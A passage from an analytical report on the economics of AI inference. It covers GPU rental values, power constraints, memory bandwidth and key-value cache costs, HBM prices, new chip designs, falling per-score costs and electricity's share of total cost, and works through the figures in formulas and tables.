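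Rents would fall to 40 cents only if so many chips sat idle that owners accepted any offer covering their running costs. Even then, customers would pay eight times the cost of the power.

If an A100 earns 95 cents an hour, one bought second-hand for $1,900 pays for itself in 2,000 hours, or less than three months. A bargain like that wouldn't last if anyone could take it. The likely explanation is that a bare chip from eBay is worth little without a server, a network and a powered room, and that the owners of these scarcer things collect much of the rent.

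### Ornn's case for old chips

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, argues that open-weight models will keep old chips earning revenue for years. A company that runs an open-weight model itself, on rented chips, can choose whichever hardware is cheapest for the job. Work that doesn't need immediate answers, such as long-running agents and large batches of tests, can also run on slow chips.

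Ornn divided each chip's rent by the number of tokens it can generate. In its sample, a million output tokens cost between $0.12 and $0.35 with the chip at full use. The lowest cost came from the oldest chip, the A100, running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that uses only 5.1 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters for each token. A million tokens cost $0.12 on the A100 and $0.27 on the H100. On Llama-2-70B, which uses all its parameters for every token, the H100 was slightly cheaper than the A100, at $0.26 against $0.28, and the much newer B200 was cheaper than both, at $0.16.

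Few users will pay these prices in practice, because they assume full use, meaning the chip never waits for a request. In Ornn's base case, which is closer to a live service, the range is $0.29 to $0.98. The figures cover only chip rent, not the engineers who set up and maintain the software. The A100's advantage over the H100 on gpt-oss-120b is based on tests that other people ran with different software, and Ornn estimated the A100's Llama figure instead of measuring it.

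Ornn also cites its prices for long contracts, which put a five-year A100 rental at 80 percent of the one-month price, against 44 to 60 percent for the newer chips. Such a contract would end when the design is more than 11 years old. SemiAnalysis once called an eight-year life for the H100 "utter nonsense". But Ornn's long-term prices are its own analysts' estimates, and no one has offered to trade at them. The A100 also started from a lower rent than the newer chips, so its high ratio could mean that most of the fall in its rent has already happened.

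The evidence from actual rentals is firmer. Between March and September 2026, the share of available A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 percent, even though the number available grew by 13 percent. Short-term rents rose by 20 percent over the same period. Ornn concedes that it can't show that open-weight models caused this. A general shortage would have had the same effect.

Ornn has a stake in how long chips hold their value, since it sells price data to people who trade and finance computing. It also plans futures contracts on H100 and H200 rents with ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. Lenders and traders will be more interested in chips that hold their value for a decade than in chips that are worthless after three years. Ornn's figures on rents and occupancy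 are still useful, and they are easier to check than its forecasts.

### When power is scarce

A shortage of chips raises the value of an old one. A shortage of power raises the cost of keeping it. If a data center has used up its grid connection, every kilowatt that goes to an old chip is a kilowatt that a new one can't have, and the owner's real cost is the profit the new chip would have made:

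profit per kilowatt-hour = (new chip's rent − new chip's full hourly cost) ÷ new chip's power draw

A Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's large racks costs about $2.40 an hour, counting its purchase price, power and share of the building, and draws 1.67 kilowatts with its supporting equipment. At the late November rent of $9.07 an hour, it earns about $4 in profit per kilowatt-hour, around 50 times the price of the electricity. An A100 and its share of the server draw 0.7 kilowatts, which costs about 5 cents an hour in electricity. But at a site with no spare power, running an A100 also costs the owner about $2.80 an hour in profit that a Blackwell could have earned with the same power, far more than the 95 cents or so that the A100 brings in.

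This calculation puts Kshirsagar's argument in numbers. The argument is sound, but it assumes the owner can get Blackwell chips. For most of 2026 many couldn't, and Goedecke points out that an owner without the capital to upgrade can keep making money from A100s. Many older buildings also lack the wiring and cooling for a rack that draws 120 kilowatts. The result also depends on rents. If Blackwell rents halved and A100 rents stayed the same, the lost profit would drop to about 90 cents an hour, and the owner would gain nothing by unplugging the A100.

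## Why does memory set so much of the cost of a token?

On an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour, a million tokens can cost from about a cent to more than three dollars, depending mostly on how many users share the chip. A model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The processor has too little room to keep them, so it fetches them again for every token it writes, and each fetch can serve one user or hundreds.

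### The simplest model

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) starts with a model that fits on one chip and answers short requests. Generating a token requires reading all N parameters from memory, which takes pN/B seconds if each parameter takes up p bytes and the memory delivers B bytes per second. The chip also does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each of the b requests in the batch, which takes 2Nb/C seconds at C operations per second.

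The chip can fetch and calculate at the same time, so a pass lasts as long as the slower of the two. It produces one token for each request, so dividing by b gives the chip time that each token uses:

chip-seconds per token = the larger of pN/(bB) and 2N/C

The first term shrinks as the batch grows, because more users share the same fetch. The second stays the same. They are equal when

b* = pC/(2B)

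Up to this batch size, the chip can take more requests without slowing anyone down, and each one makes every token cheaper. Further requests slow everyone down and save nothing, so the operator should send them to another chip. The number of parameters cancels out, so in this simple case the best batch size is the same for small and large models.

A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so fetching the model for each token takes 4.8 milliseconds. The chip does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the arithmetic for each token takes only 16 microseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time, and a million tokens take 4,800 seconds of chip time. At $2.74 an hour, the median price of completed H100 rentals in mid-October 2026,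 that costs about $3.60. At the best batch size, about 300 requests, a million tokens cost only 1.2 cents.

Storing each parameter in 4 bits means the chip has a quarter as much data to fetch, which cuts the cost for a single user to about 90 cents and the best batch size to about 75. The amount of arithmetic doesn't change, so its cost stays at 1.2 cents.

### Why real costs lie in between

In 2024, the inference company Fireworks sold tokens from Llama 3 8B, Meta's open-weight model of this size, for about 20 cents per million. That is 16 times the ideal cost and about an eighteenth of the single-user cost. Erdil estimates that inference companies charged less than twice what they paid to rent the chips, so most of the gap between 1.2 cents and 20 cents is a real cost.

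Part of the reason is the key-value cache, the record of the preceding text that the chip stores for each request. For Llama 3 8B, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the cache at 537 megabytes for a request of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes for one of 128,000. The model takes up 16 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for 119 requests of 4,000 tokens, well short of 300.

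Because the chip reads every record again for each new token, a record of K bytes changes the reading time to:

reading time per token = (pN/b + K) ÷ B

A larger batch spreads pN across more users but does not reduce K, because each user has a different record. At 4,000 tokens, K alone costs 12 cents per million tokens, ten times as much as the arithmetic. The table applies the formula to the same chip, model and rent.

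| Length of each request | Requests sharing the chip | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 1 | 209 | $3.60 |
| Very short | 300 | 209 | $0.012 |
| 4,000 tokens | 119 (memory full) | 42 | $0.15 |
| 4,000 tokens | 32 | 101 | $0.24 |
| 128,000 tokens | 3 (memory full) | 50 | $5.10 |

Tokens in the last row cost more than tokens for a single user with a short request, even though three users share the chip. In the fourth row, the operator has to leave most of the memory empty to give each user 100 tokens per second, because the chip can read only about 33 gigabytes in the hundredth of a second available for each token. Erdil points out that reading all 80 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds, and concludes that operators of Nvidia chips seldom run out of memory space before they run out of time to read it. With very long requests, space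 can run out first, as in the last row, where a fourth request wouldn't fit.

Larger models add network delay because they have to be split among chips. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs several H100s. More chips fetch the model faster, but they also have to combine their partial results several times in each layer, and the delay from this grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. Past a certain point, adding chips makes the answer slower. Erdil puts that point at 26 H100s for Llama 3 70B, which could then write at most 234 tokens per second for each user. The shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the model's size. In tests of Google's PaLM models, the shortest time was 4 milliseconds with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion.

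In the version of Erdil's model that counts only this delay, top speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest service. The premium for speed is much higher in real services because the network also limits how much data can move at once, and each request in the batch adds to the traffic. An operator who wants fast answers has to make the batch smaller, so fewer requests share the cost of each fetch.

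Demand is also uneven. A batch of 300 requires 300 people using the same model at the same moment. If only 30 are, each token costs ten times as much as in a full batch. Popular models are therefore cheaper to run than obscure ones, and work that can wait, such as checking yesterday's logs, can fill quiet hours.

A test of Nvidia's newest system, a Vera Rubin rack of 72 chips, shows how much output an operator gives up for speed. The industry group MLCommons published the results in November 2026, and Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two of them. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 per second, or 161 for each user. Serving each user five times as fast cut the system's total output to about a sixtieth.

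Smaller increases in speed cost less. SemiAnalysis tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, on agent tasks, using a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A million tokens cost 4 cents at 152 tokens per second for each user, 6 cents at 213 and 18 cents at 274, so an 80 percent increase in speed made a token four and a half times as expensive. The token counts presumably include input tokens, which would explain the low prices, but the comparison between speeds still holds.

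Many customers will pay for speed. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, report that "fast modes" sold at a premium may bring higher profit margins than ordinary service. The price of slow tokens can therefore fall while the tokens people buy remain expensive.

### Why reading costs less than writing

When a model reads a document, the chip has all the text from the start, so it can fetch the parameters from memory once and use them for every token. A 4,000-token document is in effect a batch of 4,000, far above the 300 at which an H100's arithmetic speed becomes the limit. When the model writes, the chip can't begin the next token until it has finished the last one, so each fetch yields only one token per user, and memory speed becomes the limit.

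In the worked example, reading costs 1.2 cents per million tokens even for a single user, while writing costs 15 to 24 cents with 4,000-token requests. The gap is smaller in sellers' prices. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output tokens cost only twice as much as its fresh input tokens.

One reason is that reading costs more per token as documents get longer, because the model compares each token with all the ones before it. By Erdil's formula, when an 8-billion-parameter model reaches the end of a 128,000-token document, these comparisons take up to four times as much arithmetic as everything else the model does. Averaged over the whole document, reading costs about three times as much per token as it does for a short one.

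The design of the model can also narrow the gap. DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models store a compressed version of the key-value cache, about a tenth of the usual size. In V3, this makes the comparisons during writing take about four times as much arithmetic, but the chip has much less data to fetch. Meta also shrank the cache between generations of Llama. At 128,000 tokens, the cache for Llama 2 7B would take up 69 gigabytes, four times as much as for the slightly larger Llama 3 8B. Prices don't have to follow costs, though, since a seller can make its profit on either kind of token.

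Arithmetic accounts for nearly all the cost of a monitor that reads a long transcript and answers with a single word, and arithmetic has become cheaper much faster than memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips, measured at 64-bit precision, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory speed rose 17-fold. By the formula for b*, the batch needed to keep such a chip busy grew almost fivefold.

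### Models that need more memory

The largest models are now often sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Their designers divide much of the model into blocks called experts, 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and each token goes through only a few. This saves arithmetic but little memory, because the chips must hold every expert in case a token needs it.

It doesn't save much fetching either, once many users share the model. If each token uses one expert in s, and the tokens choose at random, Erdil calculates the share of the experts that a batch of b requests needs:

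share of experts fetched = 1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ

With s equal to 32, one request needs 3 percent of the experts, 32 requests need 64 percent and 100 requests need 96 percent. For a large batch, the system therefore fetches almost the whole model, although each token uses only a small part of it. If a model uses a twentieth of its parameters for each token, the best batch on an H100 is 20 times as large as for a dense model, or about 6,000 requests. Few services have that many requests at once, and the key-value caches would need far more memory than the chips have.

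Reasoning models strain memory differently because they write their intermediate steps as output tokens. Memory limits the generation of these tokens, and each one lengthens the key-value cache.

Agents combine long inputs with short outputs. In a test set that SemiAnalysis built from 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*). Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that such work now dominates inference traffic, and that servers can reuse more than 95 percent of the key-value cache from one step to the next. At that rate, the chip reads only about 7,000 new tokens for the median request. But the operator has to store the rest of the cache while the agent runs a program or waits for a person. For a model the size of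 Llama 3 8B, the full cache for that request would take up about 19 gigabytes, nearly a quarter of an H100's memory.

Dropping the record frees the space, but the chip then has to read everything again. WEKA, which sells data storage, and Nebius, which rents out AI data centers, measured this waste in a test described by Nexithon Technologies. Eight B300 chips ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro for eight hours, serving 512 coding sessions at a time. With only HBM to store the records, 60 percent of the reading was repeated. Adding a shared store of flash memory, the kind in laptops and phones, let each chip write 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. It also raised the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44 to 97 percent. Both companies have a commercial interest in this result, and the gain would be smaller for short chats, but it fits the arithmetic.

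### What memory costs

Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, found that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Manufacturers went from stacking at most 4 memory chips in 2013 to as many as 16 in 2023, and they also fit more data into each chip. Both changes make the stacks harder to make and package. By contrast, the cost of DDR4, the ordinary memory in servers, fell between 2022 and 2025 to 0.54 times its earlier level per gigabyte and 0.45 times per unit of bandwidth.

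Memory already accounts for most of the cost of making an AI chip. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on chip components. Memory's share of that spending rose from 52 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025, while the processor's share stayed at 13 or 14 percent. Epoch's range for the 63 percent is 60 to 67 percent if only the price of memory is uncertain, and 54 to 73 percent if all the component costs are off in the least favorable direction. Spending on all components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Only part of the rise reflects a higher price per gigabyte, because newer chips also carry more memory.

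These are the chip designers' costs. Customers also pay the designers' profit, so memory is a smaller share of what a data center spends on servers.

HBM prices rose again in 2026 as demand outgrew supply, and Epoch AI reports a spike early in the year. AI chips used more than 90 percent of the HBM produced in 2025, so chipmakers could get little more by outbidding other industries. Prices of every other kind of memory also surged. Ma and Patterson expect the prices of HBM and ordinary memory to diverge again once the surge passes. The International Energy Agency expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. If HBM doubled in price and nothing else changed, the components of an AI chip would cost 63 percent more.

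Memory traffic also uses much of a chip's electricity. In an older generation of chips, fetching 64 bits from memory outside the processor took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an operation on the processor took a few. A larger batch, like better software, therefore barely changes electricity's share of the cost, while more expensive memory lowers that share.

### Ways around the bottleneck

Chip designers have already made large gains by adding memory and linking more chips tightly together. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report for Epoch, compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by their arithmetic speed. On the agentic work the report models, a GB300 does about 25 times as much as an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies, though its arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. A GB300 in a rack that links 72 chips does 1.9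 times as much as a chip of the same generation in a server that links eight.

By those figures, a B300 in an eight-chip server does about 13 times the work of an H100. In late November 2026, it rented for a little under four times as much, so agentic tokens cost less than a third as much on the B300. An H100 can still cover its cost on short requests. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a follow-up by Li, combines the index with chip sales. By that measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

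Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, and Nvidia claims it cuts the cost of a token to as little as a tenth of Blackwell's, Turing Post reports. Amazon's Trainium3 already competes on price, and in SemiAnalysis' test of agentic work it did up to 2.28 times as much per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Faisal notes that these results are a preview and leave out Rubin. All these chips use scarce HBM more efficiently, but they still depend on it.

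**Stacked flash.** SanDisk, a maker of flash memory, has proposed stacking flash chips the way manufacturers stack HBM. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a current HBM stack, and deliver data just as fast. But flash takes microseconds to start a read, about a hundred times as long as HBM, and it wears out if written to too often. It therefore suits a model's parameters, which don't change during inference, or a large library of code that changes slowly, but not the key-value cache, which grows with every token. Stacked flash would let an operator run a huge sparse model on fewer chips, but it wouldn't reduce the time a small batch spends on each fetch, because it is no faster than HBM.

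**Computing near memory.** Another approach is to shorten the distance that data travels. Putting small processors inside the memory chips gives 5 to 10 times the usual speed per watt, but programmers then have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to exchange data. Ma and Patterson prefer to put the processor on a separate chip right next to the memory or underneath it. This gives 2 to 5 times the usual speed per watt, but the pieces can be about a thousand times larger. Stacking processors and memory makes them harder to cool, so designers may have to run the processors slowly. That matters less for writing tokens than for most work, since the arithmetic units are mostly idle anyway.

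**On-chip memory.** Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, tried to avoid HBM by keeping the whole model on the processor. The Groq 3 chip has 500 megabytes of on-chip memory and reads it at 150 terabytes per second, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPU Explained* (2026). At that speed it can read all of its memory in about 3 microseconds, while an H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its own memory. Operators therefore don't need large batches to keep the chip busy, and users get very fast answers.

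Groq and Cerebras chips have limited memory capacity. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would fill 32 Groq chips, and the key-value cache for one 128,000-token request would fill another 35. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip holds 44 gigabytes, less than a third of what a 70-billion-parameter model needs at 16 bits. Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external memory. Nvidia made a deal with Groq worth about $20 billion in December 2025, according to ABI Research, and now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside its own. Nvidia presents the combination as a way to offer the fastest services. That fits the economics, since customers who pay extra for speed are the ones who can cover the cost of so many chips.

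Reading needs arithmetic and writing needs memory speed, so an operator can use different chips for each. In 2025, Nvidia announced a chip for reading, Rubin CPX, which replaced HBM with 128 gigabytes of the cheaper memory used in graphics cards. Lockwood records that by its 2026 developer conference, Nvidia had cancelled Rubin CPX and replaced it with Groq's chips, which speed up writing. Nvidia in effect switched its specialized hardware from reading to writing.

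Splitting the phases adds work because the system must move each key-value cache from one machine to another. TaiChi, a research system that Nexithon Technologies describes, can mix splitting and combining. It completed up to 40 percent more requests within set time limits than the best system that always did one or the other. Combining the phases worked better when users needed a quick first word, and splitting them worked better when users needed fast output after that.

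**Chips built for one model.** The most extreme design builds a model's parameters into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. mtrajan's *Inference Blindness* describes a chip from a 24-person team in Toronto that removes the memory bottleneck and runs models 100 times faster.

Such a chip can only run the model built into it, so its useful life ends when customers move on to a better model. If that happens after a year, the owner has to recover the whole purchase price, plus interest, in that year. Epoch's recovery factor for ordinary servers is 0.24, which means the owner has to recover 24 cents a year for each dollar spent. The yearly cost of a dollar spent on the chip would therefore be more than four times as high as for hardware that lasts five or six years. A hundredfold gain in speed could easily make up for that if the chip were always busy. But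 keeping it busy would take a great many people who still wanted an old model, so it would suit a task that stays the same for years, such as screening messages for known scams, better than a chatbot.

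## How fast are costs falling, and is electricity's share rising?

The price of reaching a given test score with an AI model has fallen roughly 5-fold to 13-fold a year since about 2023, according to the most careful estimates. Electricity's share of the cost has probably barely changed, because most of the savings come from using less computing for the same answer, which cuts chip time and power use together.

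### The price of a fixed test score

Altman wrote in February 2025 that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold every 12 months, but he didn't explain how he had measured it. At about the same time, Epoch AI made a more systematic estimate using six benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It found the cheapest model at each date that had reached a given score, then fitted a trend to the prices. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50.

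Those trends were based on little data. Epoch accepted a trend with as few as four prices, and the steepest ones began only after January 2024. Epoch also left out reasoning models, because they generate so many tokens per question that their price per token is misleading.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided that problem in *The Price of Progress* (2026, first released in November 2025) by pricing the whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, taken from Epoch's records, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Those prices came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models, and cover April 2024 to November 2025. The largest data set has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. The smallest has 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering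 test.

For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years

The logit is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 100 percent, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given time, and β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes each year. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, so the cost of the same score falls about 5.3-fold each year (e^(−1.67) ≈ 0.19).

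The main results cover only models that were worth buying when they came out, meaning no earlier model had a better score at a lower price.

| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% range | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME (competition math) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | no estimate |

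Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost each year. The SWE-bench estimate is close to useless by itself because its range includes a cost increase of almost half. The rate also depends on the score. The cost of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. So the cost of an ability seems to fall very quickly just after models acquire it, and more slowly later.

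*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a newer estimate from Epoch, covers five benchmarks in math, science and games such as chess. It finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the report's most striking example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, much faster than Epoch's overall estimate of 13-fold.

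Altman's tenfold figure therefore looks about right for a buyer who always picks the cheapest model that passes a particular test. Epoch's earlier median of 50-fold looks too high as a long-run rate.

A model that matches another on one test can still be much worse at something else. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, a flagship that OpenAI had released 11 weeks earlier at five times the price per token. On the 23 benchmarks with scores for both, Luna scored higher on 9 and lower on 14. On a test of recalling details from very long texts, Luna scored 41 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 82 percent. So for searching long documents, Luna did not offer the same ability at a fifth of the price.

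Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline across the market as a whole. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and used benchmark scores to adjust them for quality. The adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly by half. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu dropped those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the rate of decline changed by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of its original size, although the ranking of the models barely changed.

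Zhu's index probably falls more slowly because it includes models that a careful buyer would skip. Similarly, when Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those worth buying, the cost of achieving a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, with a range that includes no fall.

### Why the best models cost more to run anyway

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues measured both trends with the same data, and the trends don't conflict. At any moment, a slightly better score costs a lot more. The cost of any given score falls each year, but developers spend more than the savings to reach higher scores.

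In their example, the price of inference falls tenfold, but a 1 percent improvement in the score takes 100 times as much inference. Running the best model then costs ten times as much, even though matching any older score costs a tenth as much. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles.

The equation can also estimate how much of the progress on a test came from higher spending. For models worth buying, GPQA Diamond scores improved by 1.30 logits a year overall, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held spending constant, so about half of the apparent progress went along with higher spending. The effect was much smaller on the math and software tests, perhaps because developers made those gains through extra training, which doesn't make a model more expensive to run. The comparisons of the very best models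 rest on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the range of 3-fold to 18-fold is rough.

Zhu finds a milder version of the same thing in posted prices. The cost of a completed task stopped falling in 2025 and 2026, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has charted how the software tasks that agents can finish have grown from ones that take a person a few seconds to ones that take several hours. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that such charts leave out what the work costs. Analysts who have since looked at agents' costs disagree about whether they are rising relative to a person's wage.

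Companies can also lower their costs by relying less on the best models, and many did so in 2026. Ramp, a firm that handles corporate spending, tracks what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, but customers were also switching away from the top models, whose share of usage dropped from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September.

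Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that a second index, from the data company Silicon Data, fell 54 percent between late May and October. Agents caused some of that drop because they send the same text repeatedly. Sellers charge much less for text the model has already read, so the average price of a token can fall even if no list price has changed. Phillips also reports that businesses' spending on tokens stayed flat for two months while their usage kept rising, which Ramp had never seen before.

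Trends in list prices are also hard to interpret when models are grouped by price. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that the price of cheap models halved every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models had no clear trend. But Du defines a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A top model priced at $4 counts as mid-tier, so the flagship group can't get very cheap even if top models do. Even for the cheap models, the trend explains only about a fifth of the variation in price.

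### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Competition among the companies that run these models should keep their prices close to cost. In the sample of models worth buying, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the math test. They divided these rates by 1.43 to remove the fall in hardware costs, which left a price decline of a little over 3-fold a year. They attribute this remaining decline to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data, sparse designs, and small models trained to imitate larger ones.

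The hardware adjustment makes little difference. With Epoch's newer estimate that chips improve 1.49-fold a year, the answer is 3.1 instead of 3.2 or 3.3. The choice of models matters more. In the sample of all open-weight models, prices on GPQA Diamond fell less than cheaper hardware alone would explain, which would imply no algorithmic progress. That can't be right for the whole field, but it means the threefold rate applies to the best designs and not to the typical one.

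Closed models got cheaper faster than open ones. On GPQA Diamond the difference is only about 15 percent a year, but on the math test it is a factor of 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the difference as a rough measure of shrinking profit margins.

Algorithmic progress on this scale greatly reduces the computing needed for each answer. Chips improve much more slowly, and companies have to pay for them up front. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, warns that because buying hardware makes up so much of the total cost, a seller whose prices keep falling has to cut hardware costs at least as fast to earn the same return. The researchers also expect scarcity to eventually limit how far some costs can fall.

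### How fast chips improve

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. For each quarter, Epoch added up the computing speed of all the chips sold, across 24 types, and divided it by what buyers paid in constant dollars. Speed means the maximum number of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Without adjusting for inflation, the central estimate is 45 percent a year.

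Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year because buyers were mostly still getting the same Nvidia chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year when they moved to the Blackwell generation. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much speed per dollar as the H100.

**Experience curves.** One way to forecast whether this will last is to tie cost to production instead of to the calendar. In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. The same pattern, now called an experience curve, fits many products. Solar panels are the best-known example, with prices falling about 20 percent per doubling over several decades. The formula is:

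C = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

C is the cost of one unit at cumulative production Q, C₀ is the cost at cumulative production Q₀, and b determines how steeply cost falls as production grows. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

A time trend has a different form, C = C₀ × e^(−gt), in which cost falls at a rate g regardless of how much is produced. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), for example, uses time trends when it puts the fall in AI prices at 18 times the pace for lithium batteries. If production grows at a steady exponential rate r, then Q/Q₀ equals e^(rt), and the experience curve becomes a time trend with g = br. The two formulas then fit the past equally well, and their predictions differ only if growth changes. If growth slows, the experience curve predicts that costs will fall more slowly too, while the time trend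 predicts that they will keep falling at the same rate.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in computing power sold per quarter at 2.5-fold a year. When sales grow exponentially for long enough, cumulative production grows at the same rate, so 2.5 can stand in for the growth of Q:

b = ln(1.49) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.435, and 2^(−0.435) = 0.74

The cost of computing would therefore fall by about 26 percent with each doubling of Q. If Q is instead the total capacity of all AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, the cost would fall by 21 percent with each doubling.

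The evidence for both numbers is weak, though they compare well with those for solar panels. The series is 12 quarters long and contains one big change of chip generation, and the curve fits the data badly within that period. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023, so by the formula performance per dollar should have more than doubled that year. It hardly changed, and it jumped only after sales growth had slowed.

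The prices also include Nvidia's large profit margin, because they are what buyers paid. If Nvidia charged less, it would look as if manufacturers had learned to make chips more cheaply. Epoch uses something closer to production cost for Google's and Amazon's own chips, so a shift in spending toward those would have the same effect. Q counts computing power, which rises whenever chips improve, even if companies spend no more on them. Better chips therefore affect both sides of the equation and create some of the relationship the curve is supposed to measure.

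### When would electricity be half the cost?

Suppose that a token takes W operations to produce. Let D be performance per dollar, the operations per second that one dollar of chip buys, and E the operations that a chip performs per joule of energy. If the owner has to recover a fraction k of the chip's price for every second it works, and electricity costs p per joule, then:

chip cost per token = k × W ÷ D

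electricity cost per token = p × W ÷ E

The ratio of the two is:

chip cost ÷ electricity cost = (k ÷ p) × (E ÷ D)

Because W cancels out, better algorithms don't change electricity's share, and neither do longer chains of reasoning, which raise W. Most improvements in how systems use their chips don't change it either, because they cut chip time and energy per token by about the same factor.

Electricity's share can rise only if D grows faster than E, which means that chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. The usual figure for efficiency comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which amounts to a doubling every two years. In Epoch's model data center, everything else now costs about 13 times as much as the electricity. If k stays the same and the price of electricity keeps pace with inflation, that gap changes over t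 years to:

13 × (1.40 ÷ 1.49)^t

Electricity reaches half the cost when t = ln(13) ÷ ln(1.49 ÷ 1.40), which is about 41 years. Small changes in either growth rate would change this result greatly.

| Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Years until electricity is half the cost | Electricity's share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (top of Epoch's range) | 15 | 30% |
| 49% (central estimate) | 41 | 13% |
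| 45% (electricity's price fixed in dollars) | 73 | 10% |
| 36% (bottom of Epoch's range) | never, the gap widens | 5% |

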